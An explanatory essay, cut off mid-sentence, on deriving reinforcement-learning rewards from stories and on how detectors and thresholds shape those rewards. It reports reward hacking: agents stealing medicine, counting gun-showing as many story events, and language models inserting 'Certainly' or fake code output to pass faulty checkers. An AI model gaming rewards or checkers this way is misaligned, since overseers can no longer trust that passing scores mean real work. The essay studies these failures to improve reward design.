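# Does deriving rewards from stories reduce specification effort, or only move it?

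## How a story becomes a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and learns to favour actions that lead to higher totals. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. Usually a designer writes it by hand, defining it directly in terms of what can happen in the environment. Since 2016, some researchers have tried deriving it instead from short stories that people write about how a task normally goes. A story-to-reward pipeline is the series of steps that turns these stories into the reward function. The researchers hope that the designer will then have less to specify and will get less of it wrong.

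*Towards Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) uses a pharmacy errand as an early test case. The agent has to bring medicine home in a small grid world with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. Buying strong drugs requires money and a prescription, buying weak drugs requires only money, and the agent can also steal things from the places that hold them. A person would probably see a doctor, withdraw cash and pay, and a story about the errand would describe the same steps. An agent rewarded only for getting the strong drugs steals them, because stealing takes the fewest actions. The program is working correctly, but its reward function covers only getting the medicine and leaves out paying for it. This gap between what a reward function rewards and what its designer wanted is called misspecification.

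### The terms

A *state* describes the world at one moment, including where the agent is, what it carries, and, if it matters, what it has already done. An *action* is anything the agent can do next, such as moving left or entering a building. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state, and training is the search for a good policy. The *reward function* R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s.

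The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k. Suppose bringing the medicine home is worth 10, theft takes 5 steps, the honest errand takes 12, and γ is 0.9. At the start, theft is then worth about 5.9 and the honest errand about 2.8. A small penalty for each step also favors theft, even without discounting.

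*Q-learning*, the training method in the early story-based work, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each action it moves the estimate part of the way towards what actually happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. After enough practice, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning optimises whatever reward function it gets, so a better learning algorithm would only find the theft sooner.

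### From stories to a tree

*Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (Riedl and Harrison, 2016) introduced Quixote, the first full story-to-reward pipeline, as preliminary work. *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) gives the most complete description of the system and tests it on a simulated bank robbery. Newer methods have since replaced several of Quixote's parts, but the order of its steps shows where the choices are made.

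The first step is to collect stories. Quixote builds on an earlier program, Scheherazade, which uses stories written by many people to learn how a situation normally unfolds. For *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence* (2012), Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues hired anonymous workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to narrate a familiar situation such as a visit to a restaurant. Each sentence had to contain a single activity and one verb, with proper names in place of pronouns and no conditionals, and the researchers supplied the cast of characters. The resulting stories read like lists of steps in the past or present tense.

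Next, software groups sentences that describe the same thing, such as "John orders food" and "Mary orders a burger". Li and colleagues compare the sentences' grammar, the meanings of their words, and where each sentence falls in its story. Position matters because a couple at the cinema may queue once for tickets and again for popcorn. A group that reaches a minimum size becomes an event, and the software discards sentences that fit no group. These events form the pipeline's event vocabulary, and anything outside it can earn no story reward.

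For each pair of events, the software then uses the stories to decide whether one must come before the other, or whether the two never occur in the same story. The result is a plot graph, which consists of the events, their "before" relations and their mutual exclusions, and sometimes a list of events that a story may leave out. A plot graph permits many sequences that nobody wrote. In the bank-robbery study, 60 written stories yielded roughly 350,000 permitted ones, most of them small reorderings of each other.

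To reward an agent for following any of these, Quixote uses a trajectory tree to record how far the agent has got. *Learning from Stories* (Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl) gives the rule for building the tree. For each story, the algorithm starts at the root and looks for the first event among the current node's children. If the event is there, the algorithm moves to it; if not, it adds the event as a new child and moves to that. It then does the same with the next event.

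Take three invented stories about the errand, already reduced to events:

- A: leave house, get prescription, withdraw money, buy strong drugs, go home
- B: leave house, withdraw money, get prescription, buy strong drugs, go home
- C: leave house, withdraw money, buy weak drugs, go home

Story A lays down a single line of five nodes. Story B shares "leave house" with it and then branches off, and story C follows B as far as the bank before it branches again:

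```
start
└── leave house
    ├── get prescription
    │   └── withdraw money
    │       └── buy strong drugs
    │           └── go home
    └── withdraw money
        ├── get prescription
        │   └── buy strong drugs
        │       └── go home
        └── buy weak drugs
            └── go home
```

Fourteen events in the stories have become eleven nodes. "Withdraw money" appears at two of them, which differ in what can follow. An agent that went to the doctor first can only go on to get the strong drugs, while an agent that went straight to the bank can still get either kind of drug.

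The tree also prevents the agent from collecting rewards by repeating one action. Stories are full of repeatable actions, such as entering and leaving buildings. If "leave house" earned a reward every time, the agent could step in and out of the front door forever and never buy anything. With the tree, the first departure moves the agent to the next node, where only going to the doctor or the bank earns a reward.

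### From the tree to a trained agent

So far everything is in words, and the agent acts in a simulated world with its own fixed list of actions. Somebody or something has to connect the two. Harrison and colleagues mention two options. A person can write the mapping by hand, as the researchers did for the pharmacy, or language-processing software can find it. In the bank-robbery version, the software turns each story sentence and each action's text label into a list of numbers, computes how similar the two lists are, and averages over all the sentences in the event. When the average exceeds a cut-off, the matching threshold, Quixote treats the event and the action as the same thing. An event that matches no action drops out of every story. (This version does the matching before it builds the tree. The pharmacy version builds the tree first and then maps its nodes.)

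An action that moves the agent to a new node of the tree earns a base amount, which Quixote multiplies by a weight, and every other action receives a small penalty. In the pharmacy version, the weight is the share of stories that contain the event, so in the toy corpus "go home" would have a weight of 1, "get prescription" two thirds, and "buy weak drugs" one third. The bank-robbery version instead uses the similarity between the event and the action. Neither paper derives the base amount from the stories. Harrison and Riedl knew of no definitive technique for setting it and left the choice to the agent's author.

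Training is then ordinary Q-learning, except that the agent's position in the tree becomes part of the state. This lets a method that looks only at the present state handle stories, where the right next event often depends on something much earlier. It also makes the problem larger. A world with 100 states, combined with the toy tree above (eleven nodes and a starting point), gives up to 1,200 combinations to learn about. The researchers accepted the longer training because Quixote needs to run only once per environment.

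Learning by trial and error also fills the gaps that storytellers leave. A storyteller who writes "John went to the bank" doesn't list the squares he crossed, so the agent finds its own way from one event to the next. It can also leave the story if another route yields more reward. The stories mark out a space of acceptable behaviour, but they only encourage the agent to stay within it as it looks for the most rewarding path, so theft remains possible. A forum post, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, quotes Riedl as saying that Quixote had not learned the lesson "do not steal" and merely preferred not to.

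### Why use stories at all

In a grid world with a short list of actions, adding a penalty for stealing would probably solve the pharmacy example, and it would take a minute. The argument for stories rests on domains where nobody can list everything to penalise. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, calls manually encoding a comprehensive set of values "intractable" for any sufficiently complex domain, including the real world. Even much smaller domains have required many hand-coded rules. Li and colleagues cite a simple model of restaurant behaviour that used 87 rules and a game about a school prom that needed more than 5,000 to capture its social dynamics.

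Stories might help because people put more into them than they could state as rules. Someone who describes a trip to the pharmacy mentions paying without having thought about theft. Riedl claims that stories carry this tacit knowledge, including social and cultural values, and that people need no training to tell them. Li and colleagues add that telling stories also helps experts pass on procedures they find hard to articulate. If that is right, a corpus of stories covers some of the cases a designer would have forgotten, and a non-programmer can supply it. *Story Shaping (2023)*, a later system, is also intended to reward an agent both for completing a task and for how it does so.

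Riedl acknowledges that the same storytelling habits also cause a problem, because people leave out what they expect their audience to know. A news report of a bank robbery contains whatever made that robbery unusual, so a system that learned from such reports would miss what all robberies have in common. This is one reason for hiring workers to write deliberately typical accounts. An outside paper, *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), objected that stories may not be detailed enough for sophisticated behaviour such as driving a car. That seems right for steering, which no one narrates, but less damaging for deciding whether to stop for an ambulance. At Quixote's launch, Riedl thought it best suited to robots that have a limited purpose and must deal with people to achieve it, according to Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values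 to Artificial Agents* (2016).

Learning from demonstration is another alternative to hand-written rewards, in which a person performs the task and the agent learns from the recording. Like storytelling, it requires little programming skill. But a demonstration is typically a complete run through the agent's own environment, so the demonstrator has to understand how that environment works, while a storyteller needs to know only how the errand goes in ordinary life. Some demonstrations also require physical movement, which Harrison and colleagues note can be a problem for elderly or disabled people.

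A demonstration consists of actions that exist in the environment, but a storyteller does not have to know the environment, so a story may contain events that the agent cannot perform and omit actions that it must perform. Whoever writes the action labels or checks the mapping still has to know the environment.

### What counts as effort

To say whether stories save work, one has to count all of it. Specification effort means here all the human work of making a reward express what is wanted, and it has several parts:

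- the number of separate decisions, such as whether a visit to the doctor earns anything;
- the hours that people spend, storytellers included;
- the expertise they need, from programming down to writing a plain sentence;
- the knowledge of the environment they need, such as which actions exist and what their labels mean;
- testing and repair: watching the trained agent, noticing the theft, changing something and training again.

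Deriving rewards from stories can take more hours of work while requiring less technical skill. Sixty storytellers will probably spend more time than one designer who types a penalty for theft, but none of them needs to know how to program.

Replacing a hand-written reward with a pipeline removes some choices. Designers using Quixote don't have to list theft, queue-jumping and everything else a customer shouldn't do, then set a penalty for each. These actions don't advance any story, so they earn no story reward.

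Many more choices are relocated, which means they leave the reward function but someone or something still has to make them. The designer used to decide whether getting a prescription counts as part of the errand. In Quixote, that depends on the people who wrote the stories and the software that grouped their sentences. Whether a given action amounts to "withdraw money" depends on a 2013 language model, which represents words by their use in text and has no information about this particular bank. Relocation can be a gain if the new decision-maker is cheaper or better informed, but otherwise it is a loss.

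A choice can also stay with the designer and become harder to see. Harrison and Riedl write that Quixote uses stories to "automatically engineer a reward function", but a person still picks the base reward and the matching threshold, and neither number looks like a statement about right and wrong. Suppose that in the toy corpus the designer sets the threshold slightly too high, and "withdraw money" fails to match the action at the bank counter. The event disappears from all three stories, A and B become identical, the tree shrinks to six nodes, and no reward depends on where the money came from. An agent in Pharmacy World could then take the cash from the bank without asking the teller, pay the pharmacist, and collect every remaining reward.

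## Choosing the events and describing the environment

In the toy pharmacy, a threshold set slightly too high removed "withdraw money" from every story. An event can also go missing earlier if it never enters the event vocabulary, the set of events the pipeline can name. It also can't earn a reward if the environment abstraction can't represent it. The *environment abstraction* is the simplified description of states and actions to which the pipeline matches stories. It can be a list of labelled actions, such as the 97 in the bank-robbery world, or a list of facts about where things are and who holds them.

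A reward machine is a small diagram of stages. Named events move the agent from one stage to the next, and some of these moves give a reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) defines a labelling function L(s, a, s′), which takes a state, an action and the state that follows, and returns the set of named events that have just happened. The machine receives only the sequence of these labels, so they must contain enough information to determine the reward.

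Suppose the designer of Pharmacy World defines a single event, "has money", which is true whether the agent asked the teller or emptied the drawer. Both runs produce the same labels, so any reward computed from those labels is the same for both, however many stories describe a polite withdrawal. Splitting the event in two would solve the problem, but someone would first have to notice that it matters how the agent got the money, which is the kind of information the stories were supposed to provide.

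### One story as a set of facts

*Story Shaping* replaces Quixote's list of actions with a list of facts, and its dozens of stories with one. Its agents play text games, in which the game prints a description of the surroundings and the player types a short command. In the game 9:05, a man wakes up to a phone call telling him to go to work. He can walk straight out of the house and win, or he can first shower, change and eat, which makes no difference to the outcome. To get the more ordinary morning, the researchers wrote one sentence about a man who eats a Pop-Tart and showers before work. The system uses such a story as follows:

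1. Before training, a language-processing model finds who did what to what in each sentence and writes the result as triples of subject, relation and object. "I drink coffee in the kitchen" becomes (You, DRINK, coffee) and (You, in, kitchen). The relation in capitals is a *verb frame*, an entry in a reference work called VerbAtlas that groups verbs by meaning. Together these triples form the story graph.
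2. During play, a second model reads the game's text and answers questions such as "Where am I?" and "What am I carrying?" The answers become triples in a world graph, which also serves as the agent's memory.
3. Whenever the world graph gains a triple, the program checks whether the story graph contains an identical one. If so, the agent earns a reward. Triples that were already in the world graph in that round of the game earn nothing.

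The agent trains on a combined reward:

r′ = r + α·r_s + β·r_e

Here r is the game's own score for the step, and r_s is the story reward, n × ρ, where n is the number of newly matched triples and ρ is a fixed positive amount for each. The agent receives the exploration reward, r_e, for triples that it has never had in its graph in any round. The factors α and β weight the story and exploration rewards, and r′ is the final reward the agent receives.

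Suppose a game does contain coffee, with ρ and α set to 1 and β set to 0.1. The agent types "drink coffee", the game's score stays at 0, and the world graph gains (You, DRINK, coffee) for the first time in any round. The agent earns 0 from the score, 1 from the story reward and 0.1 from the exploration reward, for a total of 1.1. A second cup in the same round earns nothing. In the next round the first cup earns 1, because the story reward is available again but the exploration reward is not.

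The verb frames record events that may leave no trace in the world afterwards. Drinking coffee removes the coffee, so a description of the resulting world would not show the event, but the triple (You, DRINK, coffee) does.

### What the designers still supplied

Nobody wrote a reward for showering. People had, however, already decided what kinds of facts could earn one.

For 9:05, the world graph came from Q*BERT, a game-playing agent that Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues had built without stories in mind (*How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue*, 2020). Q*BERT asks a language model a fixed set of questions. Its designers had tuned that model on 221,453 question-answer pairs about text games. To make the pairs, they ran two automatic players through a collection of games, one playing perfectly and one at random, and read the true locations, objects and attributes from the game engine. Each game's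 developers had supplied the attributes, such as "edible" or "openable".

Four rules then turn the answers into triples that link rooms to their contents, objects to their attributes, the player to the things they carry, and rooms to neighbouring rooms. None of these rules produces a triple for eating or drinking, so *Story Shaping* must also convert the agent's typed commands into verb frames. Some answers are also wrong. In a sample from the adventure game Zork1, Q*BERT's graph lists the mailbox, the windows and the trees as animate.

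The agent's commands come from templates, such as "put … in …", which the agent fills with words the game knows. *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, 2020) reports 237 templates and 697 words for Zork1. Combining any five words freely would give about 164 trillion commands, and the templates reduce this to about 115 million. The templates come with the game, so the designer doesn't have to write them, but they limit what a story can reward. If the man in a story brushes his teeth and no template can be filled to produce that action, the triple for it can never appear.

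The designers also had to pick α, β and ρ, and *Story Shaping* reports no values for them. Finally, they decided to ignore the order of events.

### When order matters

A story graph is a set of triples that doesn't record the order of events. The researchers left order out on purpose because a game may require a different order from the story's or lack some of the events, and they expected the agent to discover any real constraint by trial and error. This works if the environment enforces the order. For example, if a shop won't hand over clothes before payment, the agent learns to pay first. But the agent can't learn the order this way when the environment allows both orders and only the designer cares which one it follows.

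OfficeWorld, a standard test for reward machines, has a task of this kind. The agent moves around a 12-by-9 grid and earns 1 for going to the coffee machine and then to the office. A story describing the task would give two triples, one for being at the machine and one for being in the office. An agent that visits the office first and the machine second matches both and collects 2ρ, the same as an agent that brings the coffee. Discounting doesn't help, since it favours visiting the nearer place first. The agent could still learn the right order from the game's own score, but the story would not help. A reward machine needs only one extra stage to record that the agent has been to the coffee machine, and Quixote's trajectory tree would also distinguish the two runs.

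Experimental evidence comes from a neighbouring problem, in which an agent learns a task from one video. In *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined a common method called optimal transport, which pairs the agent's frames with the video's frames so as to minimise the total mismatch. The method doesn't constrain timing, and they constructed a case in which an agent that visits every subgoal in reverse earns the same reward as one that visits them in the right order. They also trained simulated robot arms on ten tasks, using videos that changed speed partway through. The agents averaged 0.04 of the expert's return with optimal transport and 0.50 with ORCA, the researchers' own method. ORCA multiplies the credit for each subgoal by the credit already earned for the ones before it, so skipping a step reduces the credit for every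 later one.

Order probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Dynamic time warping, another method in the same comparison, takes order into account but averaged only 0.01, because an agent can stay at an early subgoal and still collect a high reward. *Story Shaping* avoids this problem by rewarding only new triples.

ORCA's strictness also means that the policy fails if the video contains a step the robot cannot perform. A *Story Shaping* agent that finds no coffee in the kitchen loses one match and continues. Ignoring order therefore seems reasonable for a morning routine, where the story is a loose guide, but a mistake for a robot that must pick up a stick before pushing a bottle with it.

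### What the story changed

The researchers compared Q*BERT with and without a story in three games, over 20 test runs each. They designed two of the games themselves, one about buying clothes and one about getting medicine for a cold. *Story Shaping* reports these averages:

| Game | Agent | Win rate | Steps | Commonsense score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | with story | 100% | 16.30 | 3.90 of 4 |
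| 9:05 | without story | 100% | 7.25 | 0.40 of 4 |
| Shopping | with story | 100% | 12.35 | 3.70 of 4 |
| Shopping | without story | 100% | 6.30 | 0.90 of 4 |
| See Doctor | with story | 95% | 19.15 | 6.70 of 8 |
| See Doctor | without story | 95% | 14.30 | 0.70 of 8 |

The story didn't change how often the agent won, but it made the agent take longer and do more on the way, as intended. The commonsense score is weaker evidence than its name suggests, because its points come from a hand-written list, which for 9:05 contains only the Pop-Tart and shower from the story. A score of 3.90 therefore shows that the agent almost always did what the story described, but not that it learned anything else about mornings.

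The human ratings don't depend on the list. The researchers asked 30 people to compare pairs of game transcripts and say which sequence of actions expressed more common sense. For 9:05, 64% chose the agent with the story and 9% the one without, and for Shopping the split was 67% to 8%. The 54% to 23% split for See Doctor was not statistically significant. The groups were small, with at least ten people per pair. The raters were divided on which agent's actions were easier to understand, and some preferred the agent without the story because its route was shorter.

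A further experiment tested whether different stories produce recognisably different behaviour. It used LIGHT, a platform for fantasy text adventures, and four stories, one each about a thief, an adventurer, a thug and a "bum" who wants some coins for as little effort as possible. All four characters win by reaching a meadow. Another 29 people read two transcripts, one from an agent trained on the named character's story and one from an agent trained on a different character's. Depending on the character, 58% to 73% picked the right transcript, 12% to 24% picked the wrong one, and the rest couldn't tell.

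This is fairly good evidence that one short story can steer an agent, but the human-written stories closely matched their worlds. The thief's story sends him to the Hillside Manor for the gold bars and to the Sermon Hall for a small sack of gold, and all of these exist on the map under those names. Whoever wrote the story knew the environment, although storytellers aren't supposed to need that knowledge.

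### Stories from outside the game

The researchers therefore also tried stories written by ChatGPT, which had never seen the games. For 9:05, they gave it the game's opening description and asked what the man would do before going to work. One of the resulting stories includes a cup of coffee, and a story for Shopping mentions directory listings in the mall, but neither exists in the games. These few unmatched events did no visible harm, as agents trained on the stories still finished every game. Raters again thought these agents showed more common sense than agents without a story, by 71% to 14% in 9:05 and 63% to 25% in Shopping.

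The LIGHT version is a weaker test of the same thing. Before asking for any story, the researchers gave ChatGPT a tour of the map, with its rooms, most of the characters and objects in them, and the place where the game ends. They put the names of relevant characters and objects in quotation marks and told ChatGPT to state explicitly which items the player would use. The adventurer's story then sends him to the Armory for a sword, shield, armour and bow, all of which are there. Raters preferred the resulting agent to the baseline by 83% to 17%, but by then a person had written out most of the environment abstraction in the prompt. (The results also include a thug, although according to the paper's appendix ChatGPT could not produce a violent story.)

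In another trial in the appendix, ChatGPT converted its own stories into triples. It was told to give the player's actions and their effects, but for the adventurer it returned the locations of the objects, such as ("sword", "in", "Armory"). If a designer used these triples as the story graph, the agent would earn its reward for walking into the Armory and finding a sword there, whether or not it picked the sword up. The story was fine, but ChatGPT chose the wrong facts to represent it. Such mismatches between text and environment remain a problem. *Reward-Zero* (2026) still lists "brittle grounding" among the open challenges for rewards derived from language.

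### Searching for the description as well

If people find it hard to choose a good description, a program might choose one for them. In *Reward Machines* (2020), learning a reward and its labelling function together was still an open problem, and existing methods took the labels as given. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) instead treats both the reward and the labelling function as unknown and infers them from records of the states an agent passed through.

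In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) instead have a language model write two short programs. One turns the simulator's raw state into the numbers the agent observes, and the other computes the reward. Their system, LIMEN, trains agents on each pair of programs, measures how often they succeed, and returns the results to the language model with a request for a better pair. One search tries 30 pairs. LIMEN uses no stories, but the researchers also ran the search with one of the two programs held fixed, which directly tests how much depends on the description of the environment and how much on the reward.

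Searching for rewards alone failed badly on two of three grid-world tasks. In the medium one, the agent has to put a yellow pyramid next to a green square. The default observation is a 7-by-7 patch of the grid, flattened into a list of numbers. With that observation and the best reward found, agents succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 99% when LIMEN could change both the observation and the reward. In the hard task, which has several rooms and an object that changes form when picked up, the success rates were 1% and 85%. The rewards were reasonable, with bonuses for picking up the pyramid and placing it correctly, but the agents lacked usable information about the objects' relative positions. LIMEN's observation program supplied it. A story reward could fail for the same reason, since rewarding the right event achieves little if the agent can't work out how to bring it about.

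The result was reversed for a robot arm that had to follow a moving target to within two centimetres. Searching for observations alone gave 0%, because the raw state already contained enough information and the fixed reward, given only for complete success, taught the agent too little. Searching for rewards alone reached 70%, while the joint search managed 45%. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that LIMEN's observations had grown too complicated. Still, every version except joint search collapsed on at least one of the five tasks. Joint search was also unreliable. When the researchers repeated it on the hard grid world with five random seeds, three of the searches stalled below 10%.

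People still had to write both the test of success that LIMEN optimises and the documentation explaining the task, the available actions and the fields of the simulator's state. For the robot arm, the documented fields already included the distance between the gripper and the target.

### How much of this to charge to stories

A defender of stories could reply that every reward function needs a description of the environment, so most of this work would have been necessary anyway. Someone who writes a reward by hand needs variables to write it with, and so does a language model. For example, *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) prompts the model to use only attributes of the environment class it receives. On this view, only the extra work that stories require should count against them.

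For *Story Shaping*, the reply is largely right. Ammanabrolu and colleagues had already built the questions, the tuned model and the graph to help an agent play. The story reward added a much shorter list of parts: the role-labelling model, the verb frames, the conversion of commands into those frames, the matching rule, two of the three numbers (α and ρ), and the story itself.

However, a hand-written reward can work with a far narrower description. To reward a shower in 9:05, a designer needs only one variable, whether the man has showered, and can read it from the game without a graph. Someone who uses stories doesn't know in advance whether the storyteller will mention the shower, the toast or the keys, so the description has to cover whatever may come up, in terms that match the storyteller's. The work of providing this extra breadth should be counted against stories. It is small where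 a broad description already exists, as it did for Q*BERT, and large where somebody has to build one.

The effort can also recur with each new environment. Q*BERT's question-answering model was tuned to one family of games, so for LIGHT the researchers switched to KG-A2C, an older agent by Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht. KG-A2C builds its graph with a general-purpose extraction tool. Because the tool couldn't parse the way text games present information, KG-A2C's designers had to add rules by hand.

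## Detecting when an event has happened

Even with a good list of events and a good description of the environment, the system needs a test, each time the agent acts, for whether an event has just happened. This test is called a *detection predicate*. For "withdraw money", it could be a line of code that checks whether the agent's bank balance fell and its cash rose, a comparison between two pieces of text, or a question to a model that looks at a picture.

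*Story Shaping* accepts only identical triples. Most other detectors return a similarity or confidence score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a match.

### Quixote's similarity score

The 2013 language model that Quixote relies on is word2vec, which gives each word a list of numbers, or vector. Quixote adds up the word vectors in each sentence and in each action label. The similarity between an event and an action is then

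sim(E, A) = (1 / n_E) · Σ cos(e, A)

Here E is an event with n_E sentences, A is the vector of the action label, and the sum runs over the sentence vectors e in the event. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Quixote computes these scores once, before training. It then counts an event as having happened whenever a character performs any action that matched it, provided the event comes next in the trajectory tree.

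Here is an example with invented numbers. One event contains the sentences "Sally got the money", "Sally collected the cash" and "Sally took out the bills". Their cosine similarities with the label "Sally takes money from cash register" are 0.75, 0.66 and 0.57, which average 0.66. The event therefore matches the action at a threshold of 0.6, but at 0.7 it doesn't match and so drops out of every story.

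Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would accept this match, but it would accept other pairs too. Suppose the event "John sees Sally" has two sentences, whose cosines with "John shows gun to Sally" are 0.70 and 0.62. Their average is also 0.66, so no threshold can accept the correct match, getting the money, and reject the wrong one, seeing Sally.

Adding up word vectors also discards word order. "Sally gave the money to John" and "John gave the money to Sally" contain the same words, so they get the same vector and a cosine similarity of 1, even though in a bank one could describe a deposit and the other a robbery.

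### The bank-robbery study

Harrison and colleagues tested the matching in Robbery World, a small simulation with a robber called John, a bank teller called Sally, and the police. Characters can move in and out of the bank, pass objects to each other, show or fire a gun, open the cash register and stash the money. Sally can also press the alarm and call the police, who can arrive and make an arrest. These make 97 actions in total, and a single policy chooses them for all the characters. A run ends when John leaves with the money, is arrested or dies.

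The researchers reused 60 stories about John and Sally that Li and colleagues had collected under their writing rules. DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded the work, describes the main rule as one event and one verb per sentence. The storytellers' effort in following these rules probably also makes detection easier, because a sentence with two events would produce a blend of both, and a pronoun would hide who did what.

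One story has twelve sentences, from John entering the bank to his conviction for robbery. The conviction has no real counterpart among the 97 actions, because the simulation stops at the arrest. The plot graph permits roughly 350,000 event sequences, which the researchers call *plots*.

For comparison, the researchers first trained agents on two simple rewards that used no stories. One was given for reaching any ending. In the quickest ending, the police arrived at once and arrested John before he had taken anything. The other was given only if John left with the money, so he walked in, opened the register, took the money and walked out. He did this without dealing with anyone, although in every story he interacts with Sally or the police.

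They then connected the events to the actions by hand, to see how Quixote would perform with perfect matching. The resulting agent acted out a sequence that exists in the plots. Finally, they let the similarity score choose the matches at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Plots left | Tree nodes | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | A robbery in which the police never appear |
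| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Close to the behaviour under the hand-made mapping |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | John shows Sally the gun, and this counts as many different events |

As in the toy pharmacy, plots that differed only in unmatched events become identical, so the number of distinct plots falls steeply. The smaller tree also makes training easier, but it is smaller because it omits parts of the stories.

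At a threshold of 0.8, the police no longer appeared because none of their actions scored high enough against the sentences about them. At 0.7, Quixote also failed to match two events, Sally taking the money from the register and the police arriving. The agent still learned to include both, presumably because it needed them to reach later events that earned a reward. Missing an event therefore does little harm if the environment requires the agent to go through it. Robbery World doesn't require the police, so they don't appear when none of their events are matched.

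At a threshold of 0.6, Quixote made the opposite error. "John sees Sally" has no reasonable counterpart among the actions, but Quixote matched it to one that scored above the threshold. It also matched many other events to John showing the gun. The trajectory tree stops an agent from getting credit for the same event repeatedly, but it can't stop one action from counting as several different events. John got a long way through the story by showing the gun, without doing what the story described.

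The threshold of 0.7 worked best, but the researchers could only learn this by training the agents and watching what they did. Nothing in the study suggests that 0.7 would also work for a pharmacy, where the sentences and action labels would be different.

### A test that relied on the same matches

All the policies trained on stories passed the study's own test, including the one at 0.6. Harrison and colleagues called a policy consistent if its best sequence of actions corresponds to a plot used for training. To check this, they translated the actions into events using the matches that Quixote had just made. If Quixote wrongly counts showing the gun as "John sees Sally", the test does too, so the translated sequence appears in the plots and the policy passes.

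The test also compares each policy with the plots that survived matching. At 0.8, these plots no longer contained any matched police events, so a robbery without police was consistent with them. The researchers judged the reward for reaching any ending more strictly, by assuming perfect matches. The agent at 0.6 would probably have failed if they had translated its actions with the hand-made mapping.

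Harrison and colleagues noticed the problem because they inspected the actions themselves, and wrote that most people would probably find the behaviour unnatural. An independent check needs a source of judgement other than the detector, such as the hand-made mapping or human ratings of the behaviour.

### Missed events and false detections

A detector can fail to register an event that happened (a *missed event*, or false negative) or register one that didn't (a *false detection*, or false positive). Raising the detection threshold produces fewer false detections but more missed events, so the choice of threshold depends on which error does more damage.

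Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, directly compared the effects of missed and false rewards. They took a perfect detector of subgoals in games and damaged it in two ways. One version failed to reward some subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a small one-off bonus of 0.1 at places where the agent had achieved nothing. Agents trained with the false bonuses performed worse than those trained with missing rewards. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were long and had few genuine rewards, which may exaggerate the harm.

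Huang and colleagues' tests of real detectors support the same conclusion. These detectors again use the cosine to score the similarity between what the agent did and a written instruction, but with newer models than word2vec. Huang and colleagues point out that "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words but lead to very different states. The detectors still gave high scores when the researchers negated the instruction or swapped the order of its parts. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected rewards for falling off cliffs. In a grid-world navigation task, an agent trained with one of these detectors scored 12.4, compared with 24.9 for an agent trained without any language reward.

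The difference arises because an agent changes its behaviour in response to errors. If the detector misses an event, the agent loses some reward but may still reach the goal through other rewards. It may also skip a step that matters, as in the toy pharmacy, where losing "withdraw money" made theft possible. If the detector rewards something that didn't happen, the agent can learn to produce the false signal on purpose, making the error more frequent as training goes on.

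In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in one common format, the models stopped using that format and later reached a similar score to models trained with a perfect checker. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models added the word, kept their reasoning mostly correct, and stopped improving too early. When it accepted any answer containing "python", they learned to write code-like text with made-up results, and their accuracy collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the final accuracies as 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

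Errors are much less harmful when they are random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports on models that learned to write programs while random errors altered their rewards. With 5% of each kind of error, the best average score during training was 0.892, and with 30% of each it was still 0.869, although most of these results come from a single run per setting. Gupta and Joshi describe a simple measure for this case:

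J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

When errors are purely random, theory predicts that the speed of learning is proportional to J, so learning stops when J is 0 and goes backwards when J is negative. Gupta and Joshi conclude that when errors are not purely random, their pattern matters more than their rate.

Quixote's errors are systematic because it fixes its matches before training. The agent gets the reward for a false match every time it performs the action at the right point in the tree. Showing the gun at a threshold of 0.6 is therefore much closer to the "python" case than to random noise.

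### How often current detectors are wrong

Designers can now detect an event without word2vec by showing a recording to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, and asking whether the event happened. Most recent measurements come from robotics, where the event is usually the successful completion of a short task.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector identifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.50, and the best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. Detectors did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depends on whether small parts are properly in contact.

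Navasardyan and colleagues also read a sample of the reasoning behind the wrong answers, mostly from one open model. When the evidence was unclear, the model tended to conclude that the robot had succeeded. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. *RoboReward (2026)* describes similar mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robots. Gemini gave full marks to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey still hanging above the towel, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

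Newer models do very well in some settings. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, compared several of them with a detector that he had trained for the purpose, and reports these balanced accuracies:

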